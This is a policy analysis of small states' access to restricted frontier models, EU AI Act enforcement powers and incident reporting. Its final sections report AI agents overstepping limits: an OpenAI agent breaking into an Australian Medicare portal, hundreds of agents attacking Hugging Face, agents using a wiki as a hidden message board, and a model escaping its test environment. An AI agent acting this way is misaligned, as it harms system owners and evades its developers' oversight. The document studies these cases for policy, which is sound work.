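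It is unclear who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1. Mint concluded that Anthropic appeared to be following the White House's request, whereas ITPro wrote that the company had declined to submit the model. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given UK AISI no explanation. A country in Ireland's position would need to know who made the decision in order to choose between sending its diplomats to Washington and sending its cyber experts to the company.

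On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that the institute had "once again" received major American models before release. Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so the announcement does not show whether UK AISI also received Mythos 5.1.

The change took several weeks of diplomacy, including a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland and talks at the UN General Assembly, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

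| | Mythos Preview (April) | Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Tested within a week of the announcement | Tested the safeguards of the related Fable 5 before launch | No access at release |
| ENISA | No EU organisation in the original group | Offered in late May, testing confirmed on 10 September | No access as of 10 September |

### What Ireland and the other small states obtained

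If De Zoete's letter is right that nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 when it came out, the agencies of Ireland, New Zealand, Singapore, Estonia and Norway did not have it either. The export directive also denied all five access to Mythos 5 from 12 to 30 June.

Small states' access to restricted models at other times is harder to determine. Anthropic did not name the 40 or so additional organisations it admitted to its programme in April, and by the summer the programme covered more than 15 countries. A power company in Norway or an agency in Singapore could therefore have used a restricted model without the public knowing. New Zealand's government might have reasons to keep such an arrangement secret, because its cyber agency is part of an intelligence service.

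Ireland's NCSC could not test Mythos Preview in April. Talks with Anthropic could have given it a briefing like the BSI's, but neither the agency's April statement nor the coverage of ENISA's negotiations mentions such a briefing. The European route became more promising in September, when ENISA had access to models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. However, neither Bloomberg's report of the Commission's announcement nor AFP's, which The New Indian Express carried as *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), mentions an arrangement for sharing results with member states. Ireland held the presidency of the Council of the EU at the time, so it had a good opportunity to ask for one.

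The Irish agency could benefit from ENISA's access without having its own. It could describe a typical Irish hospital network, including its old software, and ask ENISA to build a copy and test the model against it. Irish officials would learn more about their own exposure from the results than from a general report on the model, and ENISA would gain a realistic test. For this to work, ENISA would need permission to pass on the results and enough staff to run tests for 27 countries.

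### Joint bargaining or a bilateral deal

Ireland on its own has little to offer Anthropic. Its market is small and its cyber agency has no established group of model testers. The EU has a large market, its own rules for AI models and an agency that can test on behalf of all its members. Joint bargaining also suits the company, which then negotiates just one contract and checks the security of just one group of testers.

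The European Commission leads a single negotiation for all EU members, so a dispute over scope that matters little to Ireland can delay Irish access for months. ENISA may also spend its testing time on systems that few Irish organisations use. Norway, Singapore and New Zealand are outside the EU and have no vote on these decisions.

Through a bilateral arrangement, UK AISI had results on Mythos Preview five months before the European Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to a Mythos model. But few small states could match the institute's budget, or find as many qualified testers even if they had the money. Singapore, with its own AI safety institute, is probably the best placed of the five to offer a developer useful tests in return for access. Estonia could offer time on its large cyber range. New Zealand's membership of the Five Eyes may help it in Washington, though the United Kingdom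 is also a member and still missed Mythos 5.1.

For Ireland, it seems better to rely mainly on the joint route and contact the company directly for briefings and urgent questions. A small state has a fair chance of getting a briefing because it takes the company little effort and doesn't require a special version of the model.

Neither route protects a state against a US government decision to cut off access. The directive of 12 June, which ended ENISA's access to Mythos 5, would have stopped a bilateral Irish arrangement the same evening. Agencies can prepare for this by running their most important tests first and saving the full records. They can also keep the test tasks and repeat them on open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw from them.

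A model's abilities can increase sharply without a new product name, so a useful access agreement would identify the exact version and specify what happens when the company replaces it. It would also specify which safeguards testers may switch off, which partners may see the results, and how long the company may keep the testers' data.

### How many governments should have access

The American official who defended the September request said the White House wanted to review new models and make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic had used similar reasoning when it gave Mythos Preview to software makers before the public.

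The effect on allies depends on which software the Americans repair. If they find a flaw in Windows or Linux and the maker publishes a patch, an Irish hospital can install it too. But attackers can also use the patch to locate the flaw, so Irish IT staff need prompt warning that a large batch of patches is coming. If the Americans spend the time repairing software that only US agencies use, other countries wait without benefiting.

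Direct access also creates a risk of leaks. A version without safeguards can be used for attacks, and each additional group of testers is another place where someone could steal or misuse it. The executive order therefore requires protection against insiders as well as outside attackers. A foreign intelligence service might also keep the flaws it finds secret and use them for its own spying.

These are strong reasons against handing over a model's parameters, because a developer can't take back a copy. They are much weaker reasons against letting a few vetted officials use the model through an interface that the company monitors and can shut off. On 12 June, Anthropic showed that it could cut off every customer's access to two models at once.

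One argument for wider access is that it helps governments defend their own systems. Two British government pilots used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in public systems. Access also lets a government check a developer's claims about a product that may affect its citizens. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told POLITICO he was deeply concerned that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks. The US government has taken over some of those decisions since June, but this gives other countries no more influence than before.

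The United States also has an interest in sharing some access to its models. Brookings argues that the June directive undermined Washington's plan to spread American AI abroad and strengthened foreign calls for "AI sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign systems. RANE expected restrictions on releases and exports to help Chinese competitors. Some of those competitors publish their models' parameters, so a government that can't get an American model for testing may come to know the Chinese ones better.

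A short period of American testing before allies get access is therefore reasonable, and the 30 days in the executive order would do a small state little harm. ENISA's five-month wait is much harder to defend. UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so a five-month delay can use up most or all of the time in which an early warning would help.

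## Information that law can compel from developers

ENISA negotiated its access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic could have refused. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents or model access from a developer and to fine one that refuses. Developers had had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not yet enforce them in April 2026, when Ireland's NCSC wrote its statement on Mythos Preview.

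### Duties on the most capable models

The strictest rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause harm across the Union. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, including by organised attempts to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the computers they run on. The Commission counts help with cyberattacks among the risks developers must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that an open licence does not exempt developers of open-weight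 models from these duties.

Most of the large developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives them an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act. Neither the Act nor the code requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. As Farrell points out, the Act requires a check before sale for high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, but not for a model like Mythos.

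### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. It sets no deadline in days, but the code of practice does, counting from the day the developer learns that its model played a part in the incident.

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
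| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

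These deadlines help a small state less than they seem to. Suppose criminals use a model to lock a hospital's records, and the staff restore them from backups after two weeks. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, covers disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is irreversible. The attack would therefore have to meet another part of the definition, for instance because patients came to serious harm. The developer may also never find out that its model was involved.

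According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), reports about high-risk AI systems go to the national authority, but reports about models go to the Commission, and Ireland receives a copy only where that is "appropriate".

### From a request for documents to a recall

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer for the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Because of those fines, an answer deserves more trust than a system card, from which a developer can omit an embarrassing test at little risk. However, officials learn only what they ask about, and the answers still describe the developer's own tests.

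Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which every member state has a seat. The Commission can appoint outside testers and request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention a model's parameters or a version without safeguards, but the wording seems broad enough for the Commission to ask for either.

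Article 93 allows the Commission to require a developer to correct a breach or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also require measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A developer may offer its own commitments first, and the Commission can make them binding.

Withdrawing a model from the EU market is a poor remedy for a cyber danger. Irish hospitals would lose a tool for finding their own security flaws, while a criminal group outside the EU would keep its account. An order to strengthen the model's safeguards would do more good, because the developer would probably change them for all its customers.

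The maximum fine under *Article 101* is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion would risk up to €900 million. The threat is credible because the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million in July under another digital law, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But a fine requires intent or negligence, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel it. If the US government again banned the export of a model, as it did in June, the developer could argue that it was not to blame for refusing access.

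### What the Commission has done since August

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with developers as the AI Office's first choice and the formal powers as being for use when dialogue is not sufficient.

The European Commission nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents model developers and 29 August was a Saturday. He adds that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Companies may leave a "simple" request about some AI systems unanswered, but Article 91 has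 no such exception for models, so these requests were binding.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One, reportedly sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. Arab 48 instead links the figure of 30 to replies about safety and security. Because the Commission has not named the recipients, outsiders cannot tell how many frontier developers had to answer questions about safety.

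The Commission's tone hardened in September. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. Its spokesman Regnier would not say when the report had arrived (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". On 11 September Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. The Commission was also building secure environments to test models itself, etailment reports.

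The furthest publicly reported step seems to be the review of the companies' replies, which was still under way on 11 October, 48 days after the date Mätzler gives. Since the summer, the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, a post that was still vacant in April, according to Farrell.

### Ireland's fifteen authorities and its AI Office

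The EU AI Act leaves most AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them, to national authorities. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls this a hybrid model. In September 2025 the Irish government announced that it had designated 15 existing bodies, each for its own field (Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, *Ireland leads the way in EU AI regulation*, 2025). They include the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission, the energy and water regulator and the health service (HSE). The NCSC, the police and the Department of Defence are not among them, so the bodies that know most about cyberattacks have no formal role under the Act.

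Ten of the 15 bodies gained their legal status from a statutory instrument of 29 July 2025, according to Matheson's *Ireland Adopts Distributed Model for AI Oversight*. The other five, including the HSE and the energy and water regulator, needed an amendment that the government was still preparing that September. An official relying on one of these five would need to check that the amendment has since been made.

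The designated authorities needed a national law before they could supervise companies and enforce the Act, as Matheson's *Irish Government Publishes Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) explains. The Bill became law in the summer of 2026. It provides for an adjudication system and criminal penalties, according to the Oireachtas' *Bill Digest* (2026), and creates the AI Office of Ireland, which ministers had earlier called the National AI Office.

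The Irish office is an independent statutory body that coordinates the other authorities, shares technical expertise with them and acts as Ireland's contact point for the Act. Its first chief executive is Paul Byrne, who came from the Medical Council, according to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 Signed into Law* (2026). By October, The Irish Times was describing the office as established. It also reported that the government had disbanded its AI advisory council, which had included academics and entrepreneurs, and considered the move somewhat premature.

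### A suspicion about a company in Dublin

Suppose the NCSC suspects that an American company's chatbot will write working exploits for anyone who phrases the request cleverly. The company has its European headquarters in Dublin.

The NCSC needs no permission to buy an account and test its suspicion, ask the company's Dublin staff questions, or warn hospitals. If there is evidence of a crime, the police can ask a court for a warrant to search the Dublin office, although the engineers who tested the model may work in California. The Act does not prevent this, because it leaves national security to the member states.

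However, no Irish authority supervises the model. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. DATUREX's *Recital 162* explains that this is meant to make the best use of expertise gathered at Union level. Under European data protection law, by contrast, the authority in the country of a company's main establishment takes the lead, which has made Ireland's Data Protection Commission the main privacy regulator for several of the world's largest technology companies. The AI Act has no such rule for models, so a headquarters in Dublin gives Ireland no power over the model.

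National authorities also have little power over the chatbot itself. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, extended the AI Office's exclusive competence to AI systems that a company builds on its own model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for law enforcement and certain high-risk systems. When the AI Office investigates a system within its competence, it can inspect premises and interview people, according to Mondaq. Officials from Brussels would therefore carry out an inspection of the chatbot's maker in Dublin.

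An Irish authority can ask for the model's technical documentation, because Article 53 requires developers to keep it ready for national authorities and the AI Office. But the code of practice routes such requests through the AI Office, and only the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

To get further, Ireland has to ask the Commission to act. Article 88 lets market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check AI products on sale, ask the Commission to use its powers when they need this for their own tasks under the Act. The NCSC would have to persuade one of these authorities to send the request. The obvious choice would be the Irish AI Office, which Matheson understands the government intends to make a market surveillance authority. The request should describe a suspected breach of Article 55, such as safeguards that the developer never tested properly. The Commission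 could reasonably answer that a general fear for Irish hospitals is a national security matter outside the Act.

The weakest part of the procedure is what Ireland can learn back.

| Route | Who can start it | What the Act entitles Ireland to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Request that the Commission use its powers (Article 88) | A market surveillance authority | Nothing specific, and no deadline |
| Request for information about the model during an investigation of a high-risk system (Article 75) | A market surveillance authority | What the AI Office considers relevant, within 30 days |
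| Complaint to the AI Office (Article 89) | A company that builds products on the model | Nothing specific |
| Report of a serious incident (Article 55) | The developer | A copy, "as appropriate" |

Only the second route has a deadline, which was in the Act as adopted in 2024. This route would suit an Irish regulator examining, for example, a hospital's triage software that another company built on the model. But the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, so the route is of little use before then.

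Commission officials may tell their Irish colleagues more than the Act requires, and Ireland's representative on the Board can ask for more. But the NCSC has no right to an answer that it could pass on to hospitals.

### Models that never reach the European market

The Act's rules for models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. The Act defines this as the first supply of the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A restricted release can meet this definition. If Anthropic supplies Mythos to a single European bank as part of its business, the model is probably on the market even though the public cannot buy it. A company that supplies no one in the EU has a much better argument that the duties do not apply.

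It is disputed whether the Act applies to a model before release. Farrell argues that it covers a model from the start of its main training if the developer plans to offer it in the EU, and he cites a recital about risks "along the entire lifecycle of the model". The Commission also expects developers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. However, Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. These positions can be reconciled for a model with a planned European launch, since the developer has to prepare for its duties anyway, but this is much harder for a model whose developer says it will never launch it in Europe.

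Internal use is the most difficult case. According to a recital, the model rules should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether a model that helps to write the next commercial model is "essential" to it. An internal model can still endanger outsiders if someone steals it or its agents escape a test environment.

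The testing exclusion does not cover tests "in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned trials of an AI system. The phrase poorly describes agents that leave a closed test and act on the open internet, although they do reach the real world. Until the Commission or a court settles these points, a small state should assume that it may learn about an internal model only if the developer chooses to report.

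### Norway, Singapore and New Zealand

Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends most single-market law to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. An EU regulation binds Norway only after a joint committee has added it to the EEA Agreement and Norway has written it into national law. The Norwegian government published a draft AI law in June 2025 and aimed to have it in force in late summer 2026, but that date depended on the committee's decision. A Norwegian official should check that both steps are complete before relying on any right under the EU AI Act. Even after both steps, Norway will have no vote on EU changes to the Act.

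Singapore relies mainly on voluntary frameworks for AI, and New Zealand preferred existing laws to a general AI statute in its 2025 AI strategy. Both countries' cyber agencies have powers over domestic computers and networks that may help them work out what a model did in an attack, but those powers do not cover test results that a developer holds in California.

All three countries still benefit when the Commission makes a developer improve a model sold worldwide. But they have no reporting deadline of their own. This weakness also affects larger states. Australia, for example, was notified late of an incident this year.

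### Influence or control

Pooled enforcement gives a small member state the same advantage as joint bargaining over access, because a developer would be reluctant to leave a market of about 450 million people. Ireland also has a conflict of interest, since it hosts these companies and depends on their taxes. Privacy groups have long accused its data protection regulator of acting too slowly against them. With the Commission in charge, other member states need not worry that Ireland is protecting a large employer.

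The drawback is that Ireland cannot decide what the Commission investigates or when. The NCSC published its first judgement of Mythos Preview in six days, whereas the Commission was still reading replies to its first requests after 48 days. An Irish request about one old hospital system would compete with copyright disputes for the Commission's attention. The Commission also assesses whether a developer complies with the Act, but a developer can comply fully even if its model makes attacks on Irish hospitals easier.

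For Ireland, the gain in influence outweighs the loss of control because the State never had much control. An Irish law requiring a foreign developer to hand over test results would be hard to enforce and would probably conflict with the Commission's exclusive powers. A right to a reply from the Commission would be more useful. The Commission could promise to answer a national authority's request within a fixed period, such as the 30 days it already has for high-risk systems, and to send national cyber agencies a confidential summary of any evaluation relevant to cyberattacks. Meanwhile, Ireland could decide which of its authorities will send the NCSC's requests to the Commission, so that it doesn't have to decide during an attack.

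## What incidents have shown, and how states learned of them

In June 2026 an OpenAI AI agent got into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. An agent is a program in which a model carries out a task by itself over many steps, such as searching the web and running code. Australia learned of the incident from an email that OpenAI sent almost three months later. Australia is not a small state, and it has large security agencies and an AI safety institute, but like Ireland it has no frontier developer and depends on companies like OpenAI.

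### The agent in the Medicare portal

During an internal test, OpenAI asked an AI agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got past the restrictions on Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal in the early hours of 19 June. The most detailed account of the incident comes from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, which a minister released on 23 November after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline.

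OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or login details, deleted data, or kept a way back in. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes a company spokesperson as saying the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", and nothing public contradicts him. But most details of what the agent did come from the company that ran it, and the government has not released the findings of its own review.

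In September Marles said that the agent's contact with three other Australian websites, including that of the Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared to have been "entirely normal" and had involved only public information. Documents released in November show that the agent tried to get non-public data from the Institute's website and failed. This supports his statement that only public information was involved, but trying to get non-public data is not normal use of a website. A foreign agency that relied on the September statement would not have known about the attempt.

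### Where the 83 days went

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
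| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public | 97 |

Some accounts date the intrusion to 18 June, which makes the delay 84 days. They are probably using the US date, since it was still 18 June there when the agent got in. The elapsed time between the intrusion and the email was an hour or two less than 83 days.

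Neither OpenAI nor Australia is known to have noticed the incident during its first 54 days. OpenAI found it only after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, when the company searched back through what it described as billions of agent runs. Australia's own systems did not detect the breach. Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), but the public still has no answer. When the review ended, Marles said it had found Australia's cyber agencies to be among the best in the world. That may be true, but even a strong central agency can easily miss an intrusion into an old portal that holds nothing secret. The statistics portal was a dated system, and the responsible minister now wanted its data moved elsewhere.

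OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". That explanation is hard to accept in full. Services Australia started with one email and confirmed the flaw within four days of reading it, including a weekend. OpenAI had the agent's records and could have sent a short warning in August and the details later.

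Australia itself caused the last part of the delay. OpenAI emailed a public address for tips about security flaws, and nobody checked the inbox for more than 35 hours. The prime minister's office, the Australian AI Safety Institute and the cyber coordinator heard about the intrusion nine days after the email. Albanese called the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. OpenAI had better contacts for reporting an intrusion by its own agent than an inbox suited to researchers who find flaws in websites. Marles had met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an automated compilation of news reports. OpenAI later apologised and announced an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task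 force* (2026).

A legal deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident can shorten only the middle part of the delay, which is the time the developer takes to report it. If OpenAI had written within 72 hours of recording the incident, Australia would still not have heard until 57 days after the intrusion. To shorten the first part, before the developer learns of the incident, the developer has to monitor its agents while they work or the website's owner has to notice the intruder.

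### Why the European clocks bind the victim

The EU's NIS2 directive, which Ireland has yet to write into national law, sets three reporting deadlines for operators of essential services. An operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification with a first assessment within 72 hours, and a final report one month after that notification. The reports go to the national CSIRT or another competent authority. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia was under these rules in this case, but the deadlines provide a rough benchmark for both.

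| Report | Deadline | For OpenAI, aware on 12 August | For Services Australia, aware on 11 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 13 August | 12 September |
| Incident notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 15 August | 14 September |
| Final report | One month after the notification | 15 September | 14 October |

OpenAI's first email would have come four weeks after the early warning was due. Services Australia took four days to investigate the breach and report it to the cyber agency ASD, according to HeadTopics, so it would also have been late, but only by days.

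NIS2 would put no such duty on a company in OpenAI's position. The directive requires each organisation it covers to report incidents that significantly affect its own services. When a developer's agent breaks into someone else's server, the developer's services keep running, so it has nothing to report under NIS2. A developer that also sells cloud computing may fall under the directive, but then it reports attacks on its cloud.

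This division made sense when lawmakers could assume that intruders were criminals or spies, who would not report themselves. But when an AI agent breaks into a system without its developer intending it, the developer is identifiable, has a legal department and keeps records of what the agent did. It may also know about the intrusion weeks before the victim does. A rule that requires only victims to report therefore leaves out the party with the best information.

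The victim's reporting period may also never start, because it begins only when the victim becomes aware of the incident. Services Australia was unaware for 84 days. NIS2 also requires reports only of significant incidents, meaning those that caused or could have caused severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. An intrusion that exposed file names and aggregate statistics might not qualify. Operators may voluntarily report lesser incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't).

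The AI Act's reporting duties apply to developers, but the agent in the Medicare case used an unreleased internal OpenAI model. If the same thing had happened to an Irish health service portal, OpenAI could have argued that the Act's model rules did not cover that model.

### Other agents that reached outside systems

In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack before the developer did. OpenAI's agents broke into the platform between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their cyber skills. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* notes that the company made this public on 21 July. METR later found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined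 the attack.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, but OpenAI took a week to recognise the agents as its own. It may have helped that Hugging Face is a technology company and that hundreds of agents leave more traces than one. Its discovery also led to the OpenAI review that uncovered the Medicare case. If this American company had not noticed the intrusion on its own network, Australia might still not know that its portal had been breached.

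| Case | Who noticed first | Who told whom |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July; OpenAI named its own agents on 21 July |
| Three organisations that Anthropic's models breached in tests since April | Unclear | Anthropic told the public on 30 July |
| An Austrian wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board | Unclear | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September; the European Commission said two days later that it had received a report |
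| US government websites that OpenAI's agents probed over the summer | Apparently OpenAI | OpenAI told the public in September |

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports the Anthropic cases and attributes them to tests that the company had set up wrongly. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by 9 September. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) is the source for the row on American websites. Probing a website means looking for weaknesses, which an agent can do without getting in, so this row should not count as a breach without further evidence.

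The last column matters most for a small state. In all four cases, the public learned of the agents' role because the developer voluntarily disclosed it or confirmed what had happened. Even Hugging Face could not tell at first whose agents had attacked it.

### What an incident proves and what it leaves open

These cases show that developers' agents get into outside systems without permission. Before the summer, an Irish official could have regarded this as a laboratory finding, like the report in Anthropic's April system card of a model breaking out of its closed environment. By September, a government had confirmed a real case on its own server.

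Threat assessments usually start by identifying who wants to attack, but nobody wanted to attack the Medicare portal. The agent was looking for spending figures and, in Albanese's words, "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". A national assessment that lists only criminal groups and hostile states would omit this danger, although a hospital has to deal with a disrupted server in the same way whatever the intruder wanted.

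The case is good evidence of exposure, because a government website had a flaw that an outsider could use and that its owner had not known about. It is weaker evidence of what such agents can do against strong defences. The portal was old, and a success there doesn't show that the agent could enter a well-protected hospital network.

How often such incidents happen is unknown. Outsiders cannot calculate the rate because OpenAI has not said how many of its runs had access to the internet, and a search through billions of records may miss cases. Even a low rate could produce many intrusions. If OpenAI's review had covered one billion runs and found ten intrusions, the rate would be one in 100 million, and a company that made ten billion similar runs the next year could expect a hundred intrusions.

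It is equally uncertain whether a particular country will be next. The agent visited Australian websites because its task concerned Australia, and a test question about hospital waiting lists in Ireland could have sent it to an Irish portal. A country's risk therefore depends partly on what a developer in California happens to ask its agents, which no national agency can observe.

The disclosed cases are also a biased sample, because an incident becomes known only if someone notices it, traces it to a developer and reports it. Suppose a developer notices half of its agents' intrusions and tells the affected country about 60% of those. If the victims notice nothing themselves, the country would hear about 30% of its cases. Ireland has no publicly known case like Australia's, but under these assumptions a country with three separate intrusions would have a 34% chance (0.7³) of hearing about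 none of them.

Most of the cases came to light between July and September, when companies were searching their records, so the cluster is weak evidence of a sudden outbreak. The Medicare intrusion, for example, took place three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but became public two months after it.

Companies that search for incidents and publish them look more dangerous than companies that do neither. A ranking by known incidents would put OpenAI and Anthropic at the top, but it would not show whether a competitor that reports none has safer agents or poorer records. People who run open-weight models on their own computers may keep no records, and criminals won't publish theirs. A small state should use the disclosed cases as a list of things that can happen rather than as a forecast.

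### Proposals for a duty to report

Albanese's government ordered a rapid review on the day it announced the breach. The *Terms of Reference*, which the prime minister's department published on 24 September, told the reviewers to look at thresholds and routes for reporting AI incidents, AI companies' duties to notify, and whether existing offences deterred such conduct. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all.

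News reports disagreed about whether Australia would require companies to report AI incidents. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* said companies would have to report immediately when their models go rogue. But Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the review's third recommendation as telling the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date.

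The difference arises because ministers promised more than the recommendation requires. They announced mandatory breach reporting and independent checks of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a new regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly". The details should follow by the end of 2026 and the legislation in 2027. Until then, a company in OpenAI's position can still largely decide when to notify the government. OpenAI told a parliamentary inquiry in October that it would support a reporting duty, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

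The length of the deadline is still undecided, and other parts of the law may be harder to settle. OpenAI recorded the incident by 12 August, but a company could claim that it became aware of an incident only after weeks of validation. The law would need to start the deadline when someone in the company first has reason to suspect that an agent entered a system without permission. It would also need to name a recipient who reads messages at night and at weekends.

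Another recommendation could discourage companies from reporting incidents. Under it, officials would consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company took no reasonable steps to prevent. Marles had said the Medicare incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, but the federal police received no formal report of a crime and opened no investigation. A new offence might make companies more careful, but it would also give their lawyers a reason to advise against reporting. According to HeadTopics, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. Such protection seems essential, because in a case like Medicare the government would have had no evidence without the company's help.

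The United Kingdom, another larger state, first sought reports from victims. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, used the same first two deadlines as NIS2, 24 and 72 hours. It also extended reporting to incidents that were likely to have a significant impact but had not yet had one, which would capture some near misses. These are valuable evidence because they are probably more common than disasters and reveal the same weaknesses. But the Bill's duties fall on operators of essential services and certain of their suppliers, including data centres and companies that manage IT for others. If an agent got into a British hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it once it noticed, but building the agent would not in itself require the developer to report. Under these rules, the British government could have waited as long as Australia did to learn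 of an incident.

Ireland can avoid the last part of the Australian delay without legislation. The NCSC could give the main developers one address for reports about their own agents, have duty staff monitor it at all hours, and agree in advance who informs the affected body and the minister. It could also ask developers to send a first notice before they finish investigating, with the time of the intrusion and the systems involved. The NCSC could not punish a company that ignored the request, but a company that had agreed to it would find it hard to justify another email to a public inbox.

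## The Irish parliamentary committee's examination of AI and security

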